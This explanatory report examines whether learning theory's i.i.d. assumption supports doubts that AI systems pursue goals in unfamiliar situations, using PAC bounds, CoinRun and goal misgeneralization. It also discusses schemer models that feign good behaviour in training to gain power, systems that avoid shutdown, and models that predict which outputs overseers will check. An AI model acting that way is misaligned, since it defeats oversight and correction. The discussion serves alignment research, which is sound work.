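# The i.i.d. assumption in learning theory and doubts about AI goal pursuit outside the training distribution

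## The disagreement and the concepts it uses

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new ones. Its standard results rest on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all of them, old and new, come independently from the same source. This assumption fails when AI systems in use meet situations unlike anything in their training data, as they often do. How a system behaves in such situations matters to the engineers who deploy it and to a dispute about AI risk. Some arguments for that risk concern systems that behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards.

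*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives one such argument. It considers a future general-purpose system that developers first train on large amounts of data and then fine-tune by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. The paper argues that such a system could learn goals its developers did not intend and pursue them in situations unlike those in fine-tuning, by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For this to happen, the system must stay competent in the new situations, and its behavior must stay directed at something. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is worse than a loss of capabilities, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that has lost its capabilities can only cause accidents.

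Some machine learning researchers doubt that an AI's behavior would stay directed at any goal outside the training distribution. In its simplest form, their argument is that training shapes behavior only on inputs like the training data, so outputs on other inputs are arbitrary, and arbitrary outputs do not amount to pursuing a goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) describe and then test a similar but naive expectation that agents might act erratically in unfamiliar environments because the training objective leaves their behavior there unconstrained.

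Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, has a similar doubt for different reasons. He writes that an AI system could go wrong by narrowly pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal, and he thinks the latter is more likely. His reasons are that humans, the most intelligent creatures, pursue inconsistent goals; that language models, when they misbehave, almost never do so in pursuit of a clear goal, and are sensitive to small details of prompt wording and random seed; and that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a complex system. None of these reasons is a theorem about i.i.d. data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) take up his question and ask whether very capable systems will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by "taking nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". They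 measure how much one model's results vary when it attempts the same task many times. Such variation can occur even on familiar inputs.

### Terms from learning theory

A program that reads handwritten digits can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A *distribution* assigns probabilities to the possible examples. Here an example is an image with its correct label, and the distribution describes how often each kind of image appears with each label, for instance on mailed envelopes.

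Examples are *i.i.d.* if each comes from the same fixed distribution and no draw affects another. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) consider this assumption safe for digits collected from many different writers, but not for drug discovery. Testing a chemical compound is expensive, so chemists choose by hand which few to test, and the labeled compounds are not a representative sample of compounds in general. The standard theory assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, and the learner does not know the distribution. But the distribution must not change, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention differing training and test distributions as a departure from the standard setting.

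A *hypothesis* is one candidate function from inputs to outputs that a learning algorithm could return. One particular setting of a neural network's weights is a hypothesis: it maps every image of the right size to a digit, including images that no one would ever write on an envelope. A *loss* function puts a number on each error, for instance 1 for a misread digit and 0 for a correct one. The *risk* of a hypothesis h is its expected loss under the distribution P:

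R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], where the pair (X, Y) comes from P.

A program that misreads 2 percent of all the digits in the mail has a risk of 0.02. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody knows P. What one can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the n training examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the program misreads 15 of 1,000 training images, its empirical risk is 0.015. *Empirical risk minimization* means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk from a given set. Of two digit readers that misread 15 and 40 of the 1,000 images, it selects the one that misreads 15. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats supervised deep learning (training networks on labeled examples) as this procedure, with neural networks as the set of hypotheses. For any hypothesis fixed in advance, the empirical risk on i.i.d. data approaches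 the risk as the sample grows. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds extend this, under certain conditions, to the hypothesis that training selects.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Suppose the digit reader was trained on American mail and then sorts European mail, in which many sevens have a bar through them. If barred sevens made up a small share of the training images, the program now receives familiar kinds of images in different proportions. If the training distribution never or almost never produced barred sevens, they are *off-distribution*, and so is the program's behavior on them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) similarly distinguishes in-distribution generalization, to new data from the same distribution, from out-of-distribution generalization, to data from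 a close but different one.

The last term is *inductive bias*, which means whatever makes a training process favor one hypothesis among those that fit the training data equally well. For example, three points on a straight line also lie on many wavy curves, so the line and the curves all have zero empirical risk. A fitting procedure that returns the line has an inductive bias toward straight lines. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Goal Misgeneralization* to explain how models go wrong on new data. Two settings of a network's weights may both do well in training but behave differently on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the weights' random starting values.

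### Goals as patterns in behavior

In this report, *goal pursuit* means only behavior that reliably brings about one kind of outcome across varied situations, whatever happens inside the system. A heater with a thermostat pursues a goal in this sense if it brings a room back to 20 degrees on mild and cold days, and after someone opens a window or lights the stove. The word "goal" can suggest wishes or plans, but this definition doesn't require them, because arguments over whether a network has any could obscure much of the dispute.

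Shah and colleagues use the word in much the same way. They call a model's behavior consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behavior as performing the corresponding task well there, without further tuning. They don't require the model to represent the goal internally or to "desire" it, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behavior. Ngo and colleagues use a more demanding definition, in which a system plans toward internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favors.

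The behavioral sense is the better place to start, because anyone who thinks off-distribution outputs are arbitrary denies even the outward pattern of goal pursuit. Without that pattern, a system would not reliably bring about any bad outcome, so the risk argument would fail whatever the system represented internally. But showing the pattern would not establish everything Ngo and colleagues argue, because an agent can repeatedly reach the same place without representing it or planning a route to it.

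There is an obvious worry that a purely behavioral definition is too cheap, since any sequence of actions fits some made-up goal, if only the goal of performing exactly those actions. Shah and colleagues guard against this by looking for a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for agents that learn from rewards. They take the agent's trajectory τ, the record of what it saw and did, and compute its probability in two ways:

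p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R;

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible "devices" d.

A device is any policy, meaning any way of mapping situations to actions, whether or not it optimizes anything. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or device is before one looks at the behavior. If p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over the agent's trajectories, the hypothesis that the agent optimizes some reward explains its behavior better than the hypothesis that it just follows some policy. The result depends partly on the choice of η, so the test still involves judgment, but it makes "adds up to a goal" a claim that behavior can count against.

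Shah and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as occurring when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to perform the task well, compared with training it from scratch. In one of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables even though it is able to set up a call.

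The definition excludes models that break down or act randomly, as Shah and colleagues say explicitly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds the same restriction into a stricter version, which requires the agent to act optimally for some other objective, and very badly by the intended one, on the new distributions. The definition cannot settle whether real systems meet this condition. The forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* conjectures that they will not, because an agent too far from its training distribution to be aligned will not act intelligently either. The same post concedes a possible exception, a network with components that are good at specific tasks and keep working in the new situation.

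### The coin at the right end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that illustrates the alternatives. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, and hitting one ends the level. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so developers can produce as many different levels as they like.

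Suppose an agent is trained on levels generated from seeds, with the coin always at the right end. Successive moments within a level are not independent, because what the agent sees next depends on its last move. But if the seeds are random and independent, whole levels are i.i.d., so we can treat each level as an example and a way of playing levels as a hypothesis. Let the loss be 0 if the agent gets the coin and 1 if it does not.

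Suppose two rules, "go to the coin" and "go to the right end", come with equal skill at dodging obstacles. They earn the same reward on every training level, so they have equal empirical risk, and they also have equal true risk under the training distribution. Even a million more levels from the same generator would not distinguish them. *CoinRun* (2023) notes that on levels with the coin at the right, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for getting to the right are the same function. Friedl and colleagues call the general situation goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two objectives have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The developers intended "go to the coin", but one cannot infer this from the training rewards alone.

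Then someone moves the coin to a ledge halfway through the level. What will the agent do?

The agent may follow the intended rule, climb to the ledge and take the coin. It may instead follow the other rule, clear every obstacle, run past the coin and end up at the right-hand wall. This would be goal misgeneralization, provided the agent could also have reached the ledge. More than one unintended rule fits the training levels, so "the other rule" stands for a family of rules. Langosco and colleagues mention "go to the tall, left-facing wall" as another candidate. Or the agent's behavior may show no pattern, so that no single outcome accounts for it. For example, it might jump on the spot in one level, fall into an obstacle in the next, take the coin in a third and stop short of the wall in a fourth.

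"No pattern" has to be a claim about one agent's behavior across many levels. Developers might run the same training recipe ten times with different random starting weights and find that five of the resulting agents always go for the moved coin, while the other five always run to the wall. Nobody could have predicted from the training rewards which kind of agent a given run would produce, yet each agent consistently pursues a goal. Only inconsistency within a single agent, not variation between training runs, would show that the agent pursues no goal.

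The example leaves two questions. The first is whether learning theory supports the answer "no pattern". The theorems assume that new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, and a level with the coin on a ledge does not. They therefore give no guarantee about such levels, and we can examine what they assume and prove to see whether that is any reason to expect noise there. The second question is whether researchers who doubt goal pursuit in new situations doubt it because of this theory. Answering it requires evidence about the reasons they give. The two answers could well differ, since a researcher might have good grounds for the doubt that don't depend on the i.i.d. assumption.

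## What an i.i.d. guarantee proves and where it stops

A PAC bound limits how far a hypothesis's risk can lie from its empirical risk. The simplest version covers a finite set H of hypotheses, and its two-step proof shows what each half of the i.i.d. assumption contributes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the proof for losses of 0 or 1.

### Deriving the bound

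Start with a single hypothesis h that someone chose before looking at any data. Its empirical risk on n examples estimates its risk in the way a poll of n random voters estimates a party's support. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such an estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|R_emp(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

With 100,000 examples, the probability of being off by 0.01 or more is at most 2 · e^(−20), or about four in a billion.

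But training does not choose h in advance. It selects h because h did well on this particular sample, and among many candidates some will do well by luck. The second step therefore makes sure that no hypothesis in H has a misleading empirical risk. It uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality over all |H| hypotheses gives

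P(some h in H is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 · |H| · e^(−2nε²).

Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of a misleading sample that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|R(h) − R_emp(h)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With a million hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. Their sum divided by 200,000 is 0.0000875, and the square root of that, about 0.009, is the bound on the gap between the error rates on the sample and on all mail. If the trained digit reader misreads 1.5 percent of the 100,000 images, its error rate on all mail is therefore between about 0.6 and 2.4 percent, unless the sample was one of the misleading 5 percent. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the bound would be about 0.004. Searching through a million candidates only roughly doubles it, because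 the bound depends on the logarithm of the size of H.

The proof needs independence to apply Hoeffding's inequality. If the sample were 100,000 copies of one image, the average loss would be 0 or 1 whatever the risk, and adding more copies would not make it a better estimate.

The proof needs the examples to be identically distributed so that their average loss settles near R(h), the risk under P. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent examples from different distributions, but then the average loss settles near the average of the expected losses under those distributions. The conclusion therefore concerns only P. If the system later meets examples from another distribution Q, its performance depends on its risk under Q, which the proof doesn't address. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) likewise describes a PAC guarantee as relating performance on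 sampled examples to expected performance under the same loss and the same distribution. Bounds on the risk under Q exist, but they need further assumptions about how Q relates to P.

### Two rules that no sample separates

The two CoinRun rules, "go to the coin" (h_coin) and "go to the right end" (h_right), show how much this leaves open. If P is the generator of the training levels, the rules never differ on a level from P:

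P(h_coin(x) ≠ h_right(x)) = 0.

This gives them equal risk under P, and the PAC bound holds for both. Now let Q be a generator that puts the coin on a ledge, and suppose for simplicity that neither rule ever hits an obstacle. Under Q, h_coin has risk 0 and h_right has risk 1, the largest possible difference. A third hypothesis, which plays perfectly when the coin is at the right end and jumps in place otherwise, has the same risk under P. The bound gives no reason to expect one of these behaviors rather than another.

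A theorem in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum number of examples for deciding between two rules. Suppose the rules differ on a random example with probability p, and one of them is correct. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify the correct rule for at least one of the two possibilities. This is because the data look the same whichever rule is correct until the sample includes an example on which the rules differ. If the generator misplaced the coin in one level in a million, the minimum would be 500,000 levels. The minimum grows without limit as p shrinks, and for p = 0 no finite sample is enough.

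In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point to the same ambiguity in neural networks and conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance that widely deployed general systems are safe.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that generalization can fail even when the distribution does not change. In a common form, the theorem assumes that each input has one of two possible labels and that every way of labeling the inputs is equally likely. Every learner then has an expected error of one half on the inputs whose labels it has not seen.

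A small example shows the whole proof. Suppose a learner must decide whether each of ten images shows a seven, and it has seen the labels of six. The other four can be labeled in 16 ways, all of which fit the data. Each of these four images is a seven in eight of the labelings and not in the other eight, so whatever the learner answers for that image is right in half of them.

Zhao uses this argument to show which sets of hypotheses are learnable. A set of hypotheses *shatters* a group of inputs if it contains a hypothesis for every possible labeling of them, and its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest group it shatters. PAC bounds hold whenever the VC dimension is finite, even if H is infinite. If the VC dimension is infinite, no algorithm can learn the set from a limited number of examples under every distribution. The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters.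 For example, the rules that classify a number x by the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension.

The theorem adds to the PAC bound by showing that a learner needs assumptions when there is no distribution shift, too. Even if the four unseen images are drawn i.i.d. from the same source as the other six, the learner can't predict their labels unless it has an inductive bias, meaning that it rules out or disfavors most of the 16 possible labelings.

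The theorem's expected error of one half is an average over possible correct labelings, and it implies nothing about whether the learner's own outputs are orderly. A learner that answers "not a seven" on every unseen image also has an expected error of one half, although its behavior is completely regular.

### Why the bounds are loose for deep networks

For deep networks, bounds of this kind are usually too weak to explain good performance even on i.i.d. data. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 100,000 examples, the formula above allows a gap of about 10.5 between two error rates that cannot differ by more than 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. VC theory does not solve the problem because, according to Zhao, its bounds for neural networks become informative only when the number of examples is at least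 comparable to the number of parameters, and many networks in use have far more parameters than examples.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which Zhao recounts, show that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, even though their accuracy on new examples is then no better than chance. A bound that covers every network of a given architecture and every distribution has to allow for this case, so it cannot explain why the same architecture does well on real labels.

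Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory can explain why large networks generalize, provided the bound depends on the network that training found and not on the size of the whole hypothesis set. Before seeing the data, one gives each hypothesis a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/π(h)). With equal weights on a million hypotheses, this is 13.8, as before. If hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/π(h)) is roughly proportional to the network's compressed file size. A huge network then has a useful bound if it fits the data and compresses well.

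For language models, the resulting bounds are still weak. The words of a text are not independent, so the simple theory would have to treat whole documents as examples, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Document-level bounds exist, but they require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance.

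Finzi and colleagues instead bound a quantity defined for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts. They keep every context from the training text unchanged and ask how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token. In a typical case, they guarantee a loss at most 1.8 above the training loss of about 2, on a logarithmic scale where random guessing scores about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, a loss of 3.8 to choosing among 45, and random guessing to choosing among 50,000. The bound is far from vacuous, and it tightens as models and training data grow together. But it holds for a compressed and slightly altered version of the model, and it does not cover new documents.

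Other recent results have similar limits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that earlier bounds for large language models apply to modified networks rather than the ones developers trained. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, where random guessing scores 15.62. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. On familiar data, networks regularly do much better than anyone can prove they must. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still write in October 2026 that the available measures of complexity often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern networks generalize.

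### Testing a model after training

To find out how well a finished model does on familiar data, developers can skip these bounds and test it on examples that played no part in training. The set of hypotheses then has only one member, so the size of the network no longer matters and the first step of the derivation is enough.

If the model passes every test, the calculation is simpler still. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, give the following rule. Let δ now stand for the failure rate one wants to rule out, and ν for the accepted probability that a worse model passes. If the true failure rate is above δ, the probability that m independent trials all succeed is less than

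(1 − δ)^m ≤ e^(−δm),

and this is no more than ν once m is at least ln(1/ν)/δ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 300 trials without a failure. To rule out one failure in a million takes about 3 million.

The confidence applies to the test procedure, not to any particular model that passes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say explicitly that a similar test of theirs does not give the probability that a model is good given that it passed. If a developer submits 1,000 models, all with failure rates just above one in a million, about 50 of them will get through 3 million trials without a failure, though none meets the standard. The calculation also assumes that the model stays fixed, so a developer who changes it in response to the results needs to run new trials.

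Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua had in mind an AI system that acts in a simulator while a person judges whether each run was acceptable. Their rule therefore assumes that a person can recognize a bad outcome and that trials are harmless. They warn that test runs outside a simulator might be dangerous.

The rule holds whatever data the model was trained on, as long as the trials come from the distribution in which people will use the model.

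### Which distributions have to match

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Rohin Shah, who led the goal misgeneralization paper, debated what this means for safety. Hubinger started from the point that if validation data and the data the model sees in use come from the same distribution, performance on one tracks performance on the other, so the frequency of catastrophic behavior in validation limits its probability in use. Without that match, there is no comparable guarantee, and the inductive biases of training determine what the model does.

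Hubinger added that even success on i.i.d. data depends on these biases. Shah replied that this was just the no-free-lunch theorem and that he saw little danger in it, because a learner with unsuitable biases would do badly in validation and nobody would deploy it. Hubinger was concerned about a different kind of bias, one that favors models that optimize for something harmful. He thought this was possible even with i.i.d. data.

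They agreed that training and use are never exactly i.i.d. At a minimum, developers train a model on one set of examples and deploy it on another, and a capable model might detect some difference between the two, such as how much time has passed. Shah illustrated this with a model that forecasts COVID cases, which developers train on a random selection of forecasts and use for the rest. This looks like a textbook i.i.d. setting. But suppose the model forecasts sensibly until somebody factors RSA-2048, a published number that was too large for anyone to factor, and then predicts a billion cases. No training example would expose this rule, because all of them date from before the event. Under the training distribution, the model has the same risk as one that always forecasts sensibly, just as h_right has the same risk as h_coin.

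Hubinger's remedy was to keep checking a random sample of the model's answers during deployment. Shah pointed out that this applies the i.i.d. theorem again, because random sampling gives the checked and unchecked data the same distribution, wherever the training data came from. He suggested, and Hubinger agreed, that matching training data to validation data serves capability, because it makes the model score well, while matching validation data to deployment data serves safety, because it makes the score informative about deployment.

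So developers could test the CoinRun agent on levels with the coin on a ledge and obtain a valid guarantee for such levels, although it never trained on any. If it failed, they would know not to use it there. But random checks give little assurance if the model can predict which answers people will check, as Hubinger acknowledged. They also cover only the period from which the answers come, so a year of good forecasts gives no guarantee for the day after someone factors the number.

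### Averages and worst cases

All the guarantees so far concern averages. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that a driving system fails at random about once in a million trips, or that it fails every time in a situation that arises on one trip in a million. The trials described above cannot distinguish the two.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that learns to imitate human drivers. It can lower its average loss by predicting more precisely where people steer on wide, empty roads, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. They suggest replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and limit on acceptable loss. Developers can then test the model on hazards often, however rare they are on real roads.

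The all-pass test extends to this setting. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. If a model exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 1 percent of all requirements, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a test with 600 randomly chosen requirements and 35 examples of each. But the i.i.d. assumption now applies to requirements instead of situations. The 600 must be sampled independently from some distribution of requirements, and the guarantee holds only relative to that distribution.

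A worst-case guarantee would avoid the averaging altogether. György and colleagues, learning theorists at Google DeepMind, argue that AI systems need this for deductive reasoning, where a single wrong step can spoil the conclusion. They propose that researchers aim for *exact learning*, a criterion from the 1980s that demands the right answer on every possible input. In place of the risk, the quantity to minimize is the largest expected loss on any input x:

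L*(h) = sup over x of E[ℓ(h(x), Y) | X = x].

They point out that this equals the largest risk across all input distributions, provided the correct answers stay the same. Exact learning thus means doing well under every such distribution.

In their example, a learner sees pairs of 50-digit binary numbers and has to learn to tell whether the first is at least as large as the second. The rule "the first is strictly larger" gives the same answer unless the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in 10^15. A learner that picks this wrong rule therefore has a negligible average error. But by the theorem on rules that rarely differ, no learner can reliably identify the right rule from fewer than about 560 trillion random pairs, even though every pair has some chance of appearing.

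György and colleagues also extended earlier work with two generators of small logic puzzles. In that work, a network learned to solve one generator's puzzles almost perfectly but failed to generalize to the other's. When György and colleagues included written-out reasoning steps in the training data, accuracy was 100 percent on the first generator and 99.9 percent on the second. By their criterion, this is a failure of exact learning. But the network solved nearly all of the second generator's puzzles, even though an i.i.d. bound for the first generator gives no assurance about the second.

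They consider the objection that current methods may eventually remove the remaining mistakes without a change of aim. They answer that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable when one could be catastrophic. Another objection is that confirming a network is exactly right is very hard, since for 50-digit numbers there are 2^100 pairs to check. They hope formal verification will help, and think the aim can guide the design of algorithms even where nobody can confirm success. They also concede that correctness on all inputs is impossible where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition, so the proposal applies mainly to tasks with clear rules.

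The comparison task also shows that a network can behave consistently and still have a high worst-case loss. A network that learned "strictly larger" would follow one simple rule on every input, but it would be wrong on every pair of equal numbers, so its worst-case loss would be as high as possible.

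## From "no guarantee" to "noise": the inference and who makes it

The theorems leave open what a CoinRun agent will do when the coin is on a ledge. Anyone who concludes from them that it will behave erratically needs further premises. One way to reconstruct the whole argument is:

1. Training constrains a model's behavior only on the training distribution.
2. New situations lie outside the training distribution.
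3. Where training does not constrain behavior, the behavior has no pattern.
4. Behavior without a pattern does not pursue a goal.

If all four premises hold, AI systems pursue no goals in new situations.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true in the sense that training rewards cannot separate rules that agree on every training level, such as the two CoinRun rules, and so cannot settle which rule the agent follows elsewhere. It is false if it means that training doesn't affect behavior elsewhere. A network uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment that improves its play on ordinary levels can also change what it does when the coin is on a ledge. Once training ends, the weights fix the agent's response to every possible level, or the probabilities of various responses if it picks its moves at random. Training produced these responses, even though the developers neither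 chose nor checked them.

The second premise is true of some new situations, and the argument needs a way to identify them. Hubinger and Shah agreed that training and use are never exactly i.i.d., if only because time passes. If any difference were enough, every deployed model would behave erratically from its first day, which doesn't happen. So the argument must concern larger or more relevant differences, and the i.i.d. theorems provide no way to measure these. For example, a later date and a moved coin can both have probability zero under the training distribution, but an agent that sees only the game screen cannot react to the date.

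The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which learning theory does not support. A PAC bound for the training levels gives no reason to expect noise, or either of the two rules, when the coin moves.

To derive noise, one has to add an assumption about how likely the various behaviors are. Suppose an agent plays 20 levels with moved coins, and each level can end at the coin, at the wall or somewhere else. If these outcomes are equally likely in each level and independent across levels, the probability that the agent does the same thing in all 20 is

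3 · (1/3)^20 = 1/3^19,

or about one in 1.2 billion. On this assumption, an agent without a pattern is almost certain.

But this is essentially the assumption of the no-free-lunch theorem, applied to the agent's outputs. If every possible behavior on unseen levels were equally likely, the agent would also behave randomly on new levels from the training generator. Trained agents often do well on such levels, so the assumption must be wrong there.

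A defender could restrict the premise to off-distribution levels and say that behavior is orderly inside the training distribution and random outside it. This is coherent, and a network might well produce garbage on inputs unlike anything it has seen. But the premise is then an empirical claim about networks, and it needs support from experiments because the theorems don't provide any.

The fourth premise is true by the behavioral definition of goal pursuit, provided the missing pattern is in outcomes. An agent may take a different route to the wall each time, so that its moves look random, and still reach the wall in every level. The pattern also has to be missing within a single agent, and the word "noise" is a problem here.

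### Two kinds of noise

Suppose developers train an agent in rooms that each contain one of ten objects, such as a key, a lamp or a ball, and reward it equally for touching any of them. They use the same recipe to train ten agents, then put each one in rooms that contain all ten objects. Each agent has a different favorite, which it picks in 95 percent of rooms. In the other 5 percent, it picks one of the remaining nine objects at random.

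Before training, nobody could have done better than chance at guessing a particular agent's favorite. The choices of all ten agents together look random, too. One agent favors the key and nine do not, so the share of all choices that go to the key is

0.1 · 0.95 + 0.9 · (0.05/9) = 0.1,

and the same is true of every other object. Ten agents that each chose at random in every room would produce the same shares. The groups differ only in who chose what:

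| | Ten agents with favorites | Ten agents choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all choices that go to the key | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that one agent picks the same object in two rooms | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that two different agents pick the same object in one room | 1% | 10% |

Information theory offers a way to separate the two kinds of variation. It measures uncertainty in bits, and the uncertainty about a choice is a sum of two parts:

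H(choice) = I(choice; agent) + H(choice | agent).

Knowing which agent is choosing removes only the first part. The total is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, in both groups. For the agents with favorites, differences between agents account for 2.88 bits and inconsistency within each agent accounts for 0.44. For the agents that choose at random, inconsistency within each agent accounts for all 3.32 bits.

So every agent in the first group has a goal in the behavioral sense, although nobody could have predicted which one. The goal is easy to discover afterwards, because an observer who knows how the group works and sees an agent pick the lamp once can be 95 percent sure that the lamp is its favorite.

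In arguing for noise, it is easy to confuse differences between training runs with randomness within a single agent. When training data leave a choice open, different runs may settle it differently, so it can sound plausible that unconstrained behavior is "random". But a study that found ten different favorites in ten runs would not show that the agents lack goals, and it would hardly reassure developers who wanted to choose the goal themselves.

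### The same premise as an argument for danger

Some people who expect AI systems to be dangerous start from the same premise, that training leaves behavior in new situations open. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On one page, they write that an AI might pursue something other than its training goal "because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that has learned to paint a barn red need not care about red barns. It might prefer moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colors, and most likely it would have many such preferences at once. Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, concludes that a capable AI would steer toward something that seems pointless and alien to people, with human extinction as a side effect.

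Both sides therefore agree that the training data do not determine what an AI does in new situations, and both conclude that something arbitrary does. Those who expect noise imagine a new random draw in every situation, as with the agents that choose an object at random in each room. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine something closer to one random draw per training run, which gives the AI odd preferences that it then keeps. The shared premise does not favor either view.

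The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, in pursuit of some other goal. In the strict version of his *counting argument*, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. More of the models that earn high reward are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

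Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Functions that merely fit the training examples can do almost anything on other inputs, so they far outnumber the fairly specific functions that generalize. By that reasoning, training should produce a function that doesn't generalize.

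Their illustration is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all the training examples has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those functions that gets even half the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

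Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well, yet ordinary training still found the networks that generalize well.

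Belrose and Pope reject the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favor any, and they give spontaneous scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objection applies at least as well to the argument for noise, which depends on all ways of filling in the unseen cases being equally probable. But the addition problems the network solved came from the same source as its training problems. For changed distributions, Belrose and Pope cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance very well even when the test data look fairly different. They call it an open question which patterns of behavior prevail in more unusual situations.

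Carlsmith replied that counting possibilities can be useful even if it gives the wrong answer in one case. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian. If we don't know his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has many more movie theaters than golf courses. Counting would have wrongly suggested that he went to the movies, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

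He agreed that evidence about Bob's actual tastes would soon outweigh any count, and that evidence about what training favors would do the same for scheming. But one has to say what that evidence shows. If training favors simple functions, schemers might benefit, since they can have very simple goals. If training favors models that behave similarly on training and test data, schemers are not obviously at a disadvantage, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. This reply has some force, because good performance on new addition problems counts against a model that behaves randomly on unseen inputs but is much weaker evidence against one that consistently pursues an unintended goal.

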